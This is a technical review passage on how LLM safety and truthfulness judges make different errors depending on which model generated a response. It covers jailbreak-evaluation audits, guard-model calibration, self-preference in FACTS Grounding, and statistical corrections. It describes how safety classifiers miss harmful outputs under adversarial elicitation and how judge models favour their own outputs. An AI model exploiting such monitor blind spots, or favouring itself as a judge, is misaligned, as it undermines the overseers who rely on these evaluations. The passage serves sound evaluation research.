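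Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed that it had a distinctive way of responding safely. Both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often marked these safe responses as harmful, but they rarely made this mistake with other models.

### How elicitation changes the errors

In the audit, direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B produced some of the responses that were hardest to judge, while direct requests to Gemma-27B produced easier ones. The effect of an elicitation method on judging difficulty therefore depends on the generating model. This is probably because each method changes what a model writes, sometimes into garbled or evasive text, and the change depends on how the developer trained the model.

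A judge's error rates on a generator can vary with the type of prompt, which makes them hard to describe with a single pair of numbers. Suppose a judge has a specificity of 95% on family F's responses to direct requests and 70% on its responses to adversarial ones, while for family R it is 85% on both. The judge will exaggerate R's harmfulness more on a benchmark of direct requests and F's more on an adversarial benchmark, so error rates from one benchmark can't be used to correct scores from the other.

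*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese requests and found that the way responses were elicited strongly affected how well the judges matched the reference labels. Disagreement with the labels rose in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and harm category when the requests were transformed. The judges caught only 0.7% to 13.8% of the unsafe responses to one transformation, which was one of the two that produced the most unsafe responses. A generator that is unusually vulnerable to that transformation would look much safer than it is. The reference labels came partly from models, with experts checking samples, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels.

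### Cut-offs and panels

JailJudge's scores put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful and harmless responses in nearly random order. The audit measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and chance is 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on these responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across elicitation methods. A different cut-off might fix the problem if the scores were merely too high, but here it exchanges missed harm for false alarms. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread in both groups, then even at an AUROC of 0.64 the best cut-off would give an accuracy of about 60% on a balanced set.

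Adding judges didn't help much either. The researchers measured agreement on each response with

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of judges that call the response harmful. With four judges, $S$ is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. On several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

Three of the judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but were right on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could a shared tendency to label responses "harmful". For example, if every judge had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 25%, and their errors were otherwise unrelated, nearly all the responses that three judges got wrong would be harmless, and the fourth judge would be right on about 25% of them.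 In either case, a majority vote would repeat the error.

### Precision and reported success rates

Studies of attacks on models often count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses to it, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of responses. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 1,000 harmless responses.

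The audit corrected for this by multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people also labelled harmful. In its main example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate. This method can collect up to 10,000 responses per request.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request before declaring a success. People labelled 22% of the flagged responses in the audit as harmful. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, a set of five would include at least one harmful response about 70% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because responses to the same request tend to resemble each other.

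A judge's precision on one model can't be assumed for another, even if its error rates are the same on both. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a judge's precision is 82% on a model that gives harmful responses 20% of the time, but 27% on one that does so 2% of the time. Multiplying the second model's flag rate by the first model's precision would give an estimated harm rate that is far too high. Multiplying by precision also leaves out the harmful responses that the judge missed.

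### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

The audit concludes that safety judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations. Its data support a narrower claim, because human labellers saw only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That filter removed most plain refusals, which are easy for judges to classify.

This sample is unusual because about four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless according to the people who labelled them. The paper describes the set as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 of the 6,642 responses were harmful, which is 22%. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls from the least harmful level to the most harmful, which fits the counts.

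The other four judges had to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones that a similar system had already mislabeled as harmful. This probably lowers their specificity compared with what it would be on all harmless responses. Suppose 850 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and the other 150 are difficult. A judge that labels 99% of the refusals and 55% of the difficult responses correctly has an overall accuracy of 92%, although it does little better than guessing on the difficult ones.

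Other studies show the same effect within a single evaluation. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one annotator agreed with the automated labels on 93 of 100 responses drawn at random, but on only 15 of 25 chosen from categories likely to be difficult. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) oversampled responses on which judges disagreed. After ambiguous cases were set aside, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of 132 responses (about 78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (about 77%).

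The original validations used an easier mix of responses. For *HarmBench*, people labelled about 600 responses, some that the classifier had marked positive and some that it had marked negative. The classifier agreed with their labels 93.2% of the time, while an early version of Llama Guard agreed only 67% of the time on the same set.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used 1,361 responses from four models and had five people rate each response. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, which the audit later used as its filter, had an average error of 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.244 on responses that people scored above zero, so its overall accuracy depended heavily on how many responses were completely harmless.

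A more recent comparison also counts against the broad claim. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on 400 responses from four older models. HarmBench's classifier, the same judge that scored 45% and 58% in the audit, agreed with people 88.3% of the time. A StrongREJECT rubric run on a newer model agreed 89.5% of the time, and reached 93.0% on a second set of 330 responses that contained no refusals. Removing refusals makes the task harder, but a good judge can still score well above the 78% it would get by calling every response in the second set a failed attack.

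Differences in definition may explain some of the audit's errors. Its labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the instructions were incomplete, whereas HarmBench's criteria exclude vague or very short attempts. But definitions are a poor explanation for StrongREJECT's false alarms, because StrongREJECT checks for useful information, and a response that provides it would normally count as compliance too.

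The human labels also contain errors. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers blindly relabelled all 84 responses where the judge and the first human label disagreed, and overturned 18 of the human labels. They didn't relabel responses where the two agreed, so any shared errors went uncorrected.

The audit still matters for studies that search many responses for a few successes, because the flagged responses determine the result. But it greatly understates the judges' accuracy on an ordinary benchmark in which most responses are refusals.

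### Guard models and ten response models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) covered more generators in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, presented at ICLR 2025. They tested nine safety classifiers on adversarial responses from ten models and measured F1 and *expected calibration error*, which compares a judge's confidence with its accuracy. If a judge is 95% confident in a group of verdicts but only 75% are correct, the gap for that group is 20 points. The overall error averages these gaps, weighted by group size.

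This table gives F1 for four of the ten generators and the range of calibration error across all ten, in per cent:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Solar | Koala | Zephyr | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 | 54.2 | 74.6 | 72.7 | 10.5–49.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.4 | 82.8 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 5.8–39.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 | 84.1 | 77.5 | 87.7 | 17.1–36.5 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 31.2 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 89.3 | 22.2–40.8 |
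| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 33.3 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 17.4–36.3 |
| HarmBench, Llama version | 70.6 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 6.4–26.7 |
| HarmBench, Mistral version | 80.0 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 3.0–30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 | 77.2 | 75.3 | 92.6 | 14.4–26.2 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 88.5 | 81.6 | 94.5 | 9.2–37.3 |

Eight of the nine judges had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, but this isn't good evidence that their error rates are different for Llama 2. F1 falls when harmful responses are rare, and Llama 2's chat models were among the hardest to attack in *HarmBench*. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 90% if half the responses are harmful and 64% if a tenth are.

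The comparison between Solar and Koala is more informative. Llama Guard's F1 was 20 points higher on Koala, while Llama Guard 3's and WildGuard's were each about 7 points higher on Solar. If each judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both generators, a difference in how often the generators produce harmful responses would move every judge's F1 in the same direction. The remaining explanations are chance and judges that respond differently to the two generators. The study gives no confidence intervals, so chance could account for the smaller gaps.

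Liu and colleagues suggest that judges trained on responses from a single model do worse on unfamiliar generators. The Aegis-Guard models were trained on Mistral's responses and did well on Zephyr, which derives from Mistral, but so did most judges. Llama Guard was trained on Llama responses but did worst on Llama 2. There is better support for the idea in the results for HarmBench's classifiers and WildGuard, which were trained on more varied responses and were generally more accurate.

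WildGuard's calibration error was 9.2% on Qwen's responses and 37.3% on Koala's, so a rule that sends only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers could work well for Qwen but miss many of the judge's errors for Koala.

### Newer generators and reasoning models

The most detailed figures on current models come from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), by the industry consortium MLCommons. It tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6. On 859 human-labelled responses from 12 models, its panel of judges missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones, giving a J of about 0.46, well above chance.

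These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless responses would give even a perfectly safe model an unsafe rate of 37.9%. The benchmark's average unsafe rate was 18.7% under attack and 11.1% without, so the false-alarm rate under attack must have been below 19%, about half the validation figure. The validation sample probably contained more borderline responses than the full benchmark, as the audit sample did.

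Maple and colleagues don't report the judges' errors for each model. They found that human labels varied more with the model than with the annotator, but this may only mean that some models were more harmful than others. They grade each model relative to a reference model and expect this to remove part of the error common to all models. But even a common error can distort a ratio. With their judges' sensitivity, if the false-alarm rate were 10%, a model that is harmful 10% of the time would appear only 1.5 times as harmful as one that is harmful 2% of the time.

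Judges do better on more representative samples. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed with human labels on whether a response was unsafe for 178 and 177 of 185 responses, sampled at random within each combination of model and test configuration. The published kappa and error counts imply that 15 responses were unsafe and the first judge flagged 20, so it overstated the number of unsafe responses by a third despite 96% agreement. Each combination had only five or six responses, too few to compare the judge's errors between models.

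Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so a researcher has to decide whether the judge should score the reasoning, the answer or both. Some responses never reach an answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 435 of 1,200 responses to one benchmark never closed the reasoning section. These and similar unfinished responses had a median length of about 58,000 characters, compared with 4,300 for finished ones. If a model family often fails to finish its responses, its score may depend on how the judge treats long, repetitive text.

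*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared its judges with three human annotators at both stages, using 80 samples. Kappa between judges and annotators was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers, and the judges' severity scores correlated with the annotators' at least as well as the annotators' scores correlated with each other. These results suggest good overall agreement, but 80 samples spread across models and stages are too few to tell us much about any one generator.

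High overall agreement between judges can also hide disagreement about the rare harmful responses. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a DeepSeek-based judge agreed on 361 of 400 responses from a reasoning model after safety training. But of the 62 responses that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, the DeepSeek judge called 26 safe. The choice of judge also affected the measured benefit of training. Llama Guard marked 252 pairs of responses as unsafe before training and safe afterwards, and the DeepSeek judge agreed with both labels for 146 of them. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was right.

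Some evidence suggests that judges agree more on how models rank than on each model's unsafe rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between judges' rankings of model checkpoints, although the unsafe rates differed. Errors mostly in one direction could shift the rates without changing the ranking if they are equally common for every model. One judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) made errors mostly in one direction, labelling many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals.

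*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped labels 1,000 times to test whether judge errors could change its ranking of models. The rankings remained similar, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Errors that consistently favour one family would not cancel out over many responses the way random errors tend to.

### Three definitions of harm

Even perfect judges can rank model families differently if they apply different definitions of harm. The March 2026 audit measured compliance, and *HarmBench* also counts a clear attempt as harmful even if the result doesn't work. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure usefulness to an attacker. Their score is

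$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. This is only an approximation of usefulness, because a detailed and convincing recipe may still fail.

Maple and colleagues measured policy violations with a rubric that scores each response from 0 to 2 on *legitimization* (whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable) and *enablement* (whether it helps someone carry out the act). For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale is a violation, so a response can violate the policy by excusing a crime without giving any instructions.

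In this invented example, each family produces 100 responses and every judge applies its definition perfectly:

| Illustration, not data | Family F | Family R | Family S | Counts as harmful under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 76 | 90 | 80 | None |
| Condemns the act but gives general background | 20 | 0 | 0 | Compliance |
| Complies readily, but the content is useless | 0 | 0 | 6 | Compliance, policy |
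| Declines to help but excuses the act | 0 | 0 | 12 | Policy |
| Gives working instructions | 4 | 10 | 2 | All three |
| **Harm rate: compliance** | **24%** | **10%** | **8%** | |
| **Harm rate: usefulness** | **4%** | **10%** | **2%** | |
| **Harm rate: policy violation** | **4%** | **10%** | **20%** | |

Family F is the worst on compliance, R on usefulness and S on policy violations. Correcting for judge error wouldn't remove these differences, because there are no errors.

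Whether a judge scores compliance or usefulness also changes how a model's capability affects the score. *HarmBench* counted failed attempts to separate a model's safety from its ability. With a usefulness score, a weak model can look safe because it cannot give dangerous help. That is appropriate for estimating present danger, but it may poorly predict how a more capable model with the same safety training would behave.

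Souly and colleagues found that the choice of definition can reverse a ranking in practice, although they compared elicitation methods, not model families. A simple check for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 relative to human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the methods correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so methods that avoided refusals more often tended to produce less useful responses.

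Judges may also differ on cases that a rubric leaves open. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), four judges scored the same stored responses and disagreed about code that had the structure of an attack but lacked the harmful part. If one model family often writes such code, its harm rate will depend on the judge until the rubric defines whether that code counts as harmful.

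## Truthfulness judges: error rates by generating model

Many factual questions have an answer key, so researchers can more easily check whether a truthfulness judge's errors depend on which model generated the answer. They have done so since 2021.

### GPT-judge

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) ran an early explicit test of whether a truthfulness judge works on a new model family. Their benchmark, *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, called GPT-judge, to mark answers as true or false. Its training data included about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had labelled. For the test, they left one model family out of the training data and measured the judge's accuracy on that family's answers.

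A version of GPT-judge trained only on answers from GPT-type models correctly judged about 90% of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with a different architecture. Accuracy on answers written by a person was 89.5%. GPT-judge had already seen every question in training, so only the generator was new in these tests.

Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar sensitivity and specificity. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy, $t$ the share of answers that people called true and $j$ the share that the judge called true. As shares of all answers, the two kinds of error are

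$$\text{false but passed} = \frac{(1-a)+(j-t)}{2}, \qquad \text{true but failed} = \frac{(1-a)-(j-t)}{2}$$

Dividing the first by $1-t$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives specificity. Doing the same with the second and $t$ gives sensitivity. Lin and colleagues published $a$, $t$ and $j$ for each generator. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming that $j$, like $a$, comes from a judge that was not trained on the generator's family.

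| Answers from | True (people) | True (judge) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 37.0% | 35.9% | 90.2% | 85% | 93% |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 20.6% | 96.2% | 91% | 97% |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 57.2% | 95.1% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-3 175B, long-form prompt | 35.7% | 40.5% | 79.8% | 78% | 81% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0% | 63.2% | 86.8% | 93% | 78% |
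| UnifiedQA 220M | 56.9% | 59.1% | 90.2% | 93% | 86% |

The judge had the same accuracy on GPT-3 350M and UnifiedQA 220M, and almost the same Youden's J (0.78 and 0.79). But it marked more of GPT-3's true answers as false and more of UnifiedQA's false answers as true. With several hundred answers of each kind, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although UnifiedQA's false answers may have been harder to spot.

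As Lin and colleagues point out, GPT-judge ranked models within each family in the same order as people did. It did not preserve that order across families. People rated GPT-3 175B with the "helpful" prompt and UnifiedQA 60M equally truthful, at 58%, but GPT-judge scored UnifiedQA six points higher.

GPT-judge's largest drop in accuracy, from 96% to 80%, came when a prompt made one model, GPT-3 175B, write long answers. Most of its errors on these long answers were false answers that it marked as true. GPT-judge also marked some long or qualified true answers as false, including a person's correct explanation of why astronauts on the International Space Station float even though gravity still acts on them.

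GPT-judge's 89.5% accuracy on the person's answers is lower than a judge would get by passing everything, because people marked 94% of those answers as true. Only about 15 of the 250 answers were false, and GPT-judge made about 26 errors, so it must have marked at least 11 true answers as false. The published figures don't show how many of the false answers it caught.

### What replaced GPT-judge

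Researchers can no longer run the original GPT-judge because OpenAI had taken down the underlying engine by February 2024. The research institute Ai2 fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to make an open replacement, *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B*. According to its model card, it is intended for judging new models' answers to the same fixed questions and may fail on new questions.

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) tested that judge and several newer ones on answers from Llama 3 and Gemma 2. People labelled 400 answers in each of five languages, 100 from each of four models. The best judge was a Gemma 2 9B model trained on the original TruthfulQA labels and machine translations of them. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque, compared with 0.71 and 0.20 for the Llama 2 judge. Labels for answers from 2021 models therefore still produced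 a useful judge for 2024 models.

These kappas pool the four generators, so, like pooled accuracy, they can hide differences between models. The published truthfulness rates only hint at the judge's errors on each model. In English, people labelled 73% of Gemma 2 27B's answers truthful on a set of 100 questions, and the judge labelled 84% truthful on all 817. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 67% and 66%. The judge may have overrated Gemma's answers more than Llama's, but the question sets differ, and with only 100 human-labelled questions, chance could explain the gap.

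Calvo Figueras and colleagues looked for family preference by training a second judge from Llama 3.1 on the same data (8 billion parameters according to the text, 70 billion according to the results table). Averaged over the five languages, the Gemma judge was about 0.75 points stricter than the Llama judge on Gemma models and 1.25 points stricter on Llama models. Any difference in family preference between the judges is therefore about half a point. This is reassuring, but both judges learned from the same labels and could share other biases.

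Another option is to replace the judge with multiple-choice questions. A version of TruthfulQA released in January 2025 has two answer options per question, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* recommends it over the older version with more options, where a model can look for the odd one out. The UK AI Security Institute's *TruthfulQA* evaluation also uses multiple choice and calculates simple accuracy. Multiple choice removes judge error, but it tests whether a model recognises a true answer rather than whether it writes one. The options can also give the answer away. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple classifier that separates true from false options without seeing the question, using six surface features such as negation, hedging and length.

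### Grading against a reference answer

Truthfulness judges do one of three tasks. Some compare an answer with a reference answer, some check it against a supplied document, and others rely on what they learned in training. The generating model can affect the judge's errors in each task, but in different ways.

A judge given a reference answer mainly has to decide whether two short texts agree. To find where this goes wrong, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times, using a setting that makes the grader's output more random, and read the responses whose grades varied most. The original SimpleQA grader was inconsistent on approximate numbers, soft refusals, claims that the information doesn't exist, and correct answers that included extra information. Model families can differ in how often they produce these kinds of responses.

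The format of a numerical reference answer can change the grade. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 as incorrect. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365, which makes 8,333 correct. They also told the grader to consider only the part of a response that directly answers the question, so that a model that gives long answers doesn't lose marks for harmless additions.

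Studies differ in how they grade extra material. *Cortex* (2026), which also uses SimpleQA questions, tells its grader to mark an answer incorrect if it adds a false claim. But the reference answer covers only one fact, so if a model names the right footballer and adds his birthplace, the grader has to check the birthplace from its own knowledge. The grader will check more content this way for a model family that writes longer answers, even on a benchmark with an answer key.

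### Abstention and hedging

The hardest distinction for a truthfulness judge is often between a wrong answer and no answer. In Haas and colleagues' results, o3 declined or failed to commit on 0.7% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 66.1%. Errors in recognising non-answers therefore affect these two models very differently.

If the grader wrongly marked 5% of non-answers as incorrect, it would misgrade about 33 of Claude Sonnet 4's responses to 1,000 questions and almost none of o3's. Claude's accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 36.9% to 33.6%, while o3's would stay at 52.0%. Accuracy over all questions wouldn't change for either model, because neither grade counts as correct.

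*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that with the original grading prompt, the judge too readily graded irrelevant or garbled answers as "not attempted". On the outputs of one model, HCX SEED 14B Think, a revised prompt raised agreement with human experts on whether an answer was "not attempted" from 75.3% to 97.6%. The check doesn't show whether the revised prompt works as well for models that fail in other ways.

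A grader can favor a style of answer even when it follows its rules perfectly. Under the SimpleQA Verified prompt, if the right number is 120,000, "100k" counts as incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. If a model family habitually writes "around", its accuracy on attempted questions will therefore exclude some of its wrong answers. The prompt is stricter about other hedges, since "it may be" followed by a wrong name still counts as incorrect.

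A grader could also reasonably mark a hedged correct answer as either correct or "not attempted". The SimpleQA Verified prompt accepts such an answer if the model commits to it. *Cortex* describes its "not attempted" grade as including uncertainty, although its prompt mentions only answers that admit ignorance, refuse or are too vague.

Rankings also depend on how researchers count non-answers. Claude Opus 4 ranked ninth of 13 models on SimpleQA Verified by accuracy over all questions (19.2%), but second by accuracy on the questions it attempted (54.1%). TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true. UnifiedQA 60M and GPT-3 175B with the "helpful" prompt each scored 58% for truth, but only 8% of UnifiedQA's answers were both true and informative, compared with 21% of GPT-3's.

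Counting uninformative answers as true can also distort comparisons between languages. Calvo Figueras and colleagues' judge rated the base version of Llama 3 70B as more truthful in Spanish (59%) than in English (44%), but the model also gave more uninformative answers in Spanish. A separate judge trained to detect such answers agreed well with people on this base model (kappa of 0.78). Agreement was poor only on instruction-tuned models, which gave very few uninformative answers.

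### Checking against a supplied document

In the second task, the judge checks whether a document supports everything in a response. This is harder than comparing short answers because one unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 10% of fully accurate responses with ten claims and 33% of those with 40. Its sensitivity will therefore be lower for families that write longer responses, even if its error rate per claim is the same for every family.

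The FACTS Grounding benchmark uses this task, with 1,719 prompts and documents of up to 32,000 tokens. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the verdicts of three judges from different developers. They chose each judge's prompt by comparing the judge's verdicts with about 400 human labels. With these prompts, the judges passed 83% to 95% of accurate responses, but also 32% to 56% of inaccurate ones.

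The second version of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), replaced the earlier judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The published results on 320 human-labelled responses imply a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 73% and 68% for GPT-5. Since 79% of the responses were accurate, a judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human labels more often than either model did.

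When errors are this common, small differences in error rates between generators matter more. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had these error rates on every generator, a real 10-point gap between two models would shrink to about 3 points in its scores. If two models were both accurate 80% of the time but its sensitivity were 5 points lower for one of them, that alone would create a 4-point gap.

### Own-family scores on FACTS Grounding

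Jacovi and colleagues report that the three judges in the first version rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. They don't give a formula, and they didn't match responses on human labels. However, they did publish every judge's score for every generator. The table shows the share of responses each judge called accurate, averaged over the public and private prompts:

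| Responses from | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |
| Two other Gemini models | 90.6% | 80.4% | 86.2% |
| Three other OpenAI models | 74.8% | 55.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 83.0% | 64.9% | 78.2% |

The first three rows can be used to estimate self-preference by comparing how each model rates its own responses with how the other two judges rate them. Claude rated its own responses 4.0 points above the average for the other two models' responses, while the other two judges rated Claude's responses 0.6 points below that average, a difference of 4.6 points in Claude's favour. The same calculation gives 3.8 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Gemini, though Gemini's figure is too small to distinguish from zero. The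 average across the three models is 3.0 points, close to the published figure.

There is less evidence of family preference. When the last three rows replace the first three, the double difference is −5.3 points for Gemini, −3.6 for GPT-4o and +3.1 for Claude. The negative values are probably a ceiling effect, because the Gemini judge passes so many responses that its scores have little room to differ. As odds ratios, the effects are 1.01, 1.05 and 1.17, all slightly in favour of the judge's family. All three judges, including GPT-4o, ranked these rows in the same order, with the OpenAI models last.

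*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found little sign of self-preference on a similar task. Its three judges, o3-mini-high, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each ranked another developer's model first. Gemini ranked itself second, with 31 unsupported responses to o3-mini-high's 29.

Using judges from several developers reduces these effects only if the panel is balanced. The second version of FACTS Grounding has a Google judge and an OpenAI judge but none from Anthropic. If each judge added 3 points to its own family's score, the average score would rise by 1.5 points for Gemini and GPT models and not at all for Claude.

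### Judging from the judge's own knowledge

A judge that is given no reference answer or source document has to supply the correct answer itself. It can pass a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that this favours generators whose errors are similar to the judge's.

Showing judges the correct answer can help them rate answers much more accurately. The audit from *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, described earlier, tested four open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,500 questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and the science question set ARC-Challenge. When the judges saw the correct answer, the gap between their ratings of known correct and incorrect answers rose from 1.59 to 3.30 points on a five-point scale, and the share of correct answers rated 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%.

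Part of this gain was almost guaranteed because the correct answer appears to have been the same text as the reference, so the judge only had to detect a match. The rubric also changed from rating truthfulness to rating consistency with the reference. The results for incorrect answers are more informative because the judge had to detect a conflict between two different texts. The fall in the average rating of incorrect answers accounts for 0.72 points of the 1.71-point gain.

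The audit doesn't test whether judges treat model families the same way, because the rated answers came from the benchmarks, not from models. A judge could separate these answers well and still be stricter with Gemma's phrasing than with Llama's. Stronger judges would probably also gain less from a reference, since they know more of the answers.

### Whether a reference gives all families a common scale

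A reference answer probably makes the judge's scale more consistent across model families, because the judge can compare each answer with a fact instead of relying on its own knowledge. This is mostly an inference from how the task works. The most direct evidence would be a judge's sensitivity and specificity for each generator, with and without a reference, and none of these studies reports both.

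Recent human checks of judges tend to pool responses from several generating models or cover only one model. Only 68 of the 320 labelled responses for FACTS Grounding are inaccurate, too few to divide among many models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge for its short-answer questions. It reports that a panel adding o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking of models, but agreement between judges can't rule out a bias they share. Measuring a judge's errors for each generating model takes much less work on benchmarks with an answer key, such as MMLU-Pro.

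Reference answers can also be wrong. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of TruthfulQA's answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checker's mistakes. In the short-answer part of FACTS, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the candidate references using a search tool, and three people then checked each one. Any error they missed would favour models that make the same mistake as Gemini, and a judge that followed the reference would repeat it.

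A reference answer also doesn't determine how to score a hedge, a refusal or an unsupported aside. Those scoring choices depend on what the score is meant to measure, and model families differ most in these behaviors. Publishing the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers separately lets readers see how much a ranking depends on those choices, but people still need to check the grader's labels on each family's answers.

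## Correcting scores and comparing models when judge error differs

Once people have labelled a sample of responses, a researcher can measure a judge's error rates and use them to correct its scores. Epidemiologists have used this simple correction since the 1970s. It works reasonably well when the labelled responses come from the model being scored. If researchers measure the error rates on one model and apply them to another, the corrected comparison can be less accurate than the raw one.

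### The Rogan-Gladen correction

As shown earlier, a judge's expected score $p$ depends on the true rate $\theta$, the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and its specificity $q_0$. Collecting the terms in $\theta$ brings out Youden's $J$:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

Plotted against the true rate, the score is a straight line that starts at the false-alarm rate and has a slope of $J$. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

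$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Model A in the first illustration gave harmful answers 10% of the time, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 13.5% of its answers as harmful. The correction gives $(0.135 - 0.05)/0.85$, which is 10%.

Lee and colleagues also showed that a raw score is too high when the true rate is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and too low when it is above. The threshold for this judge is one third, so its raw scores will overstate the harm rate of any fairly safe model.

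### Borrowed error rates

The error rates come from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses with both trusted labels and judge verdicts. Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still works when the calibration set has a different share of positives from the responses under test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in an experiment where the share of positives shifted. The average bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed below 0.007, while a method that calibrates the judge's numeric scores was off by up to 0.14.

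Error rates measured on one model's responses can be reused for later models only if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is truly positive, which is the definition of measurement invariance for a yes-or-no judge. Researchers reuse error rates on a large scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity on 164 pairs of items and applied them to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

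Model B in the illustration also gave harmful answers 10% of the time, but the judge's specificity on B was only 85%, so it reported 22.5%. If a researcher corrects that score with A's error rates, the result is $(0.225 - 0.05)/0.85$, or 20.6%. Correcting both models' scores this way widens the gap between two equally harmful models from 9 points to 10.6.

With shared error rates, the terms in $q_0$ cancel when we subtract one corrected score from the other:

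$$\hat{\theta}_B - \hat{\theta}_A = \frac{\hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_A}{J}$$

A shared correction therefore divides the raw gap by $J$. If the judge is invariant, this recovers the real gap, because the judge shrank it by the same factor. But as long as $J$ is positive, the correction can't change which model is ahead, so if the raw order is wrong, it makes the error in the gap larger.

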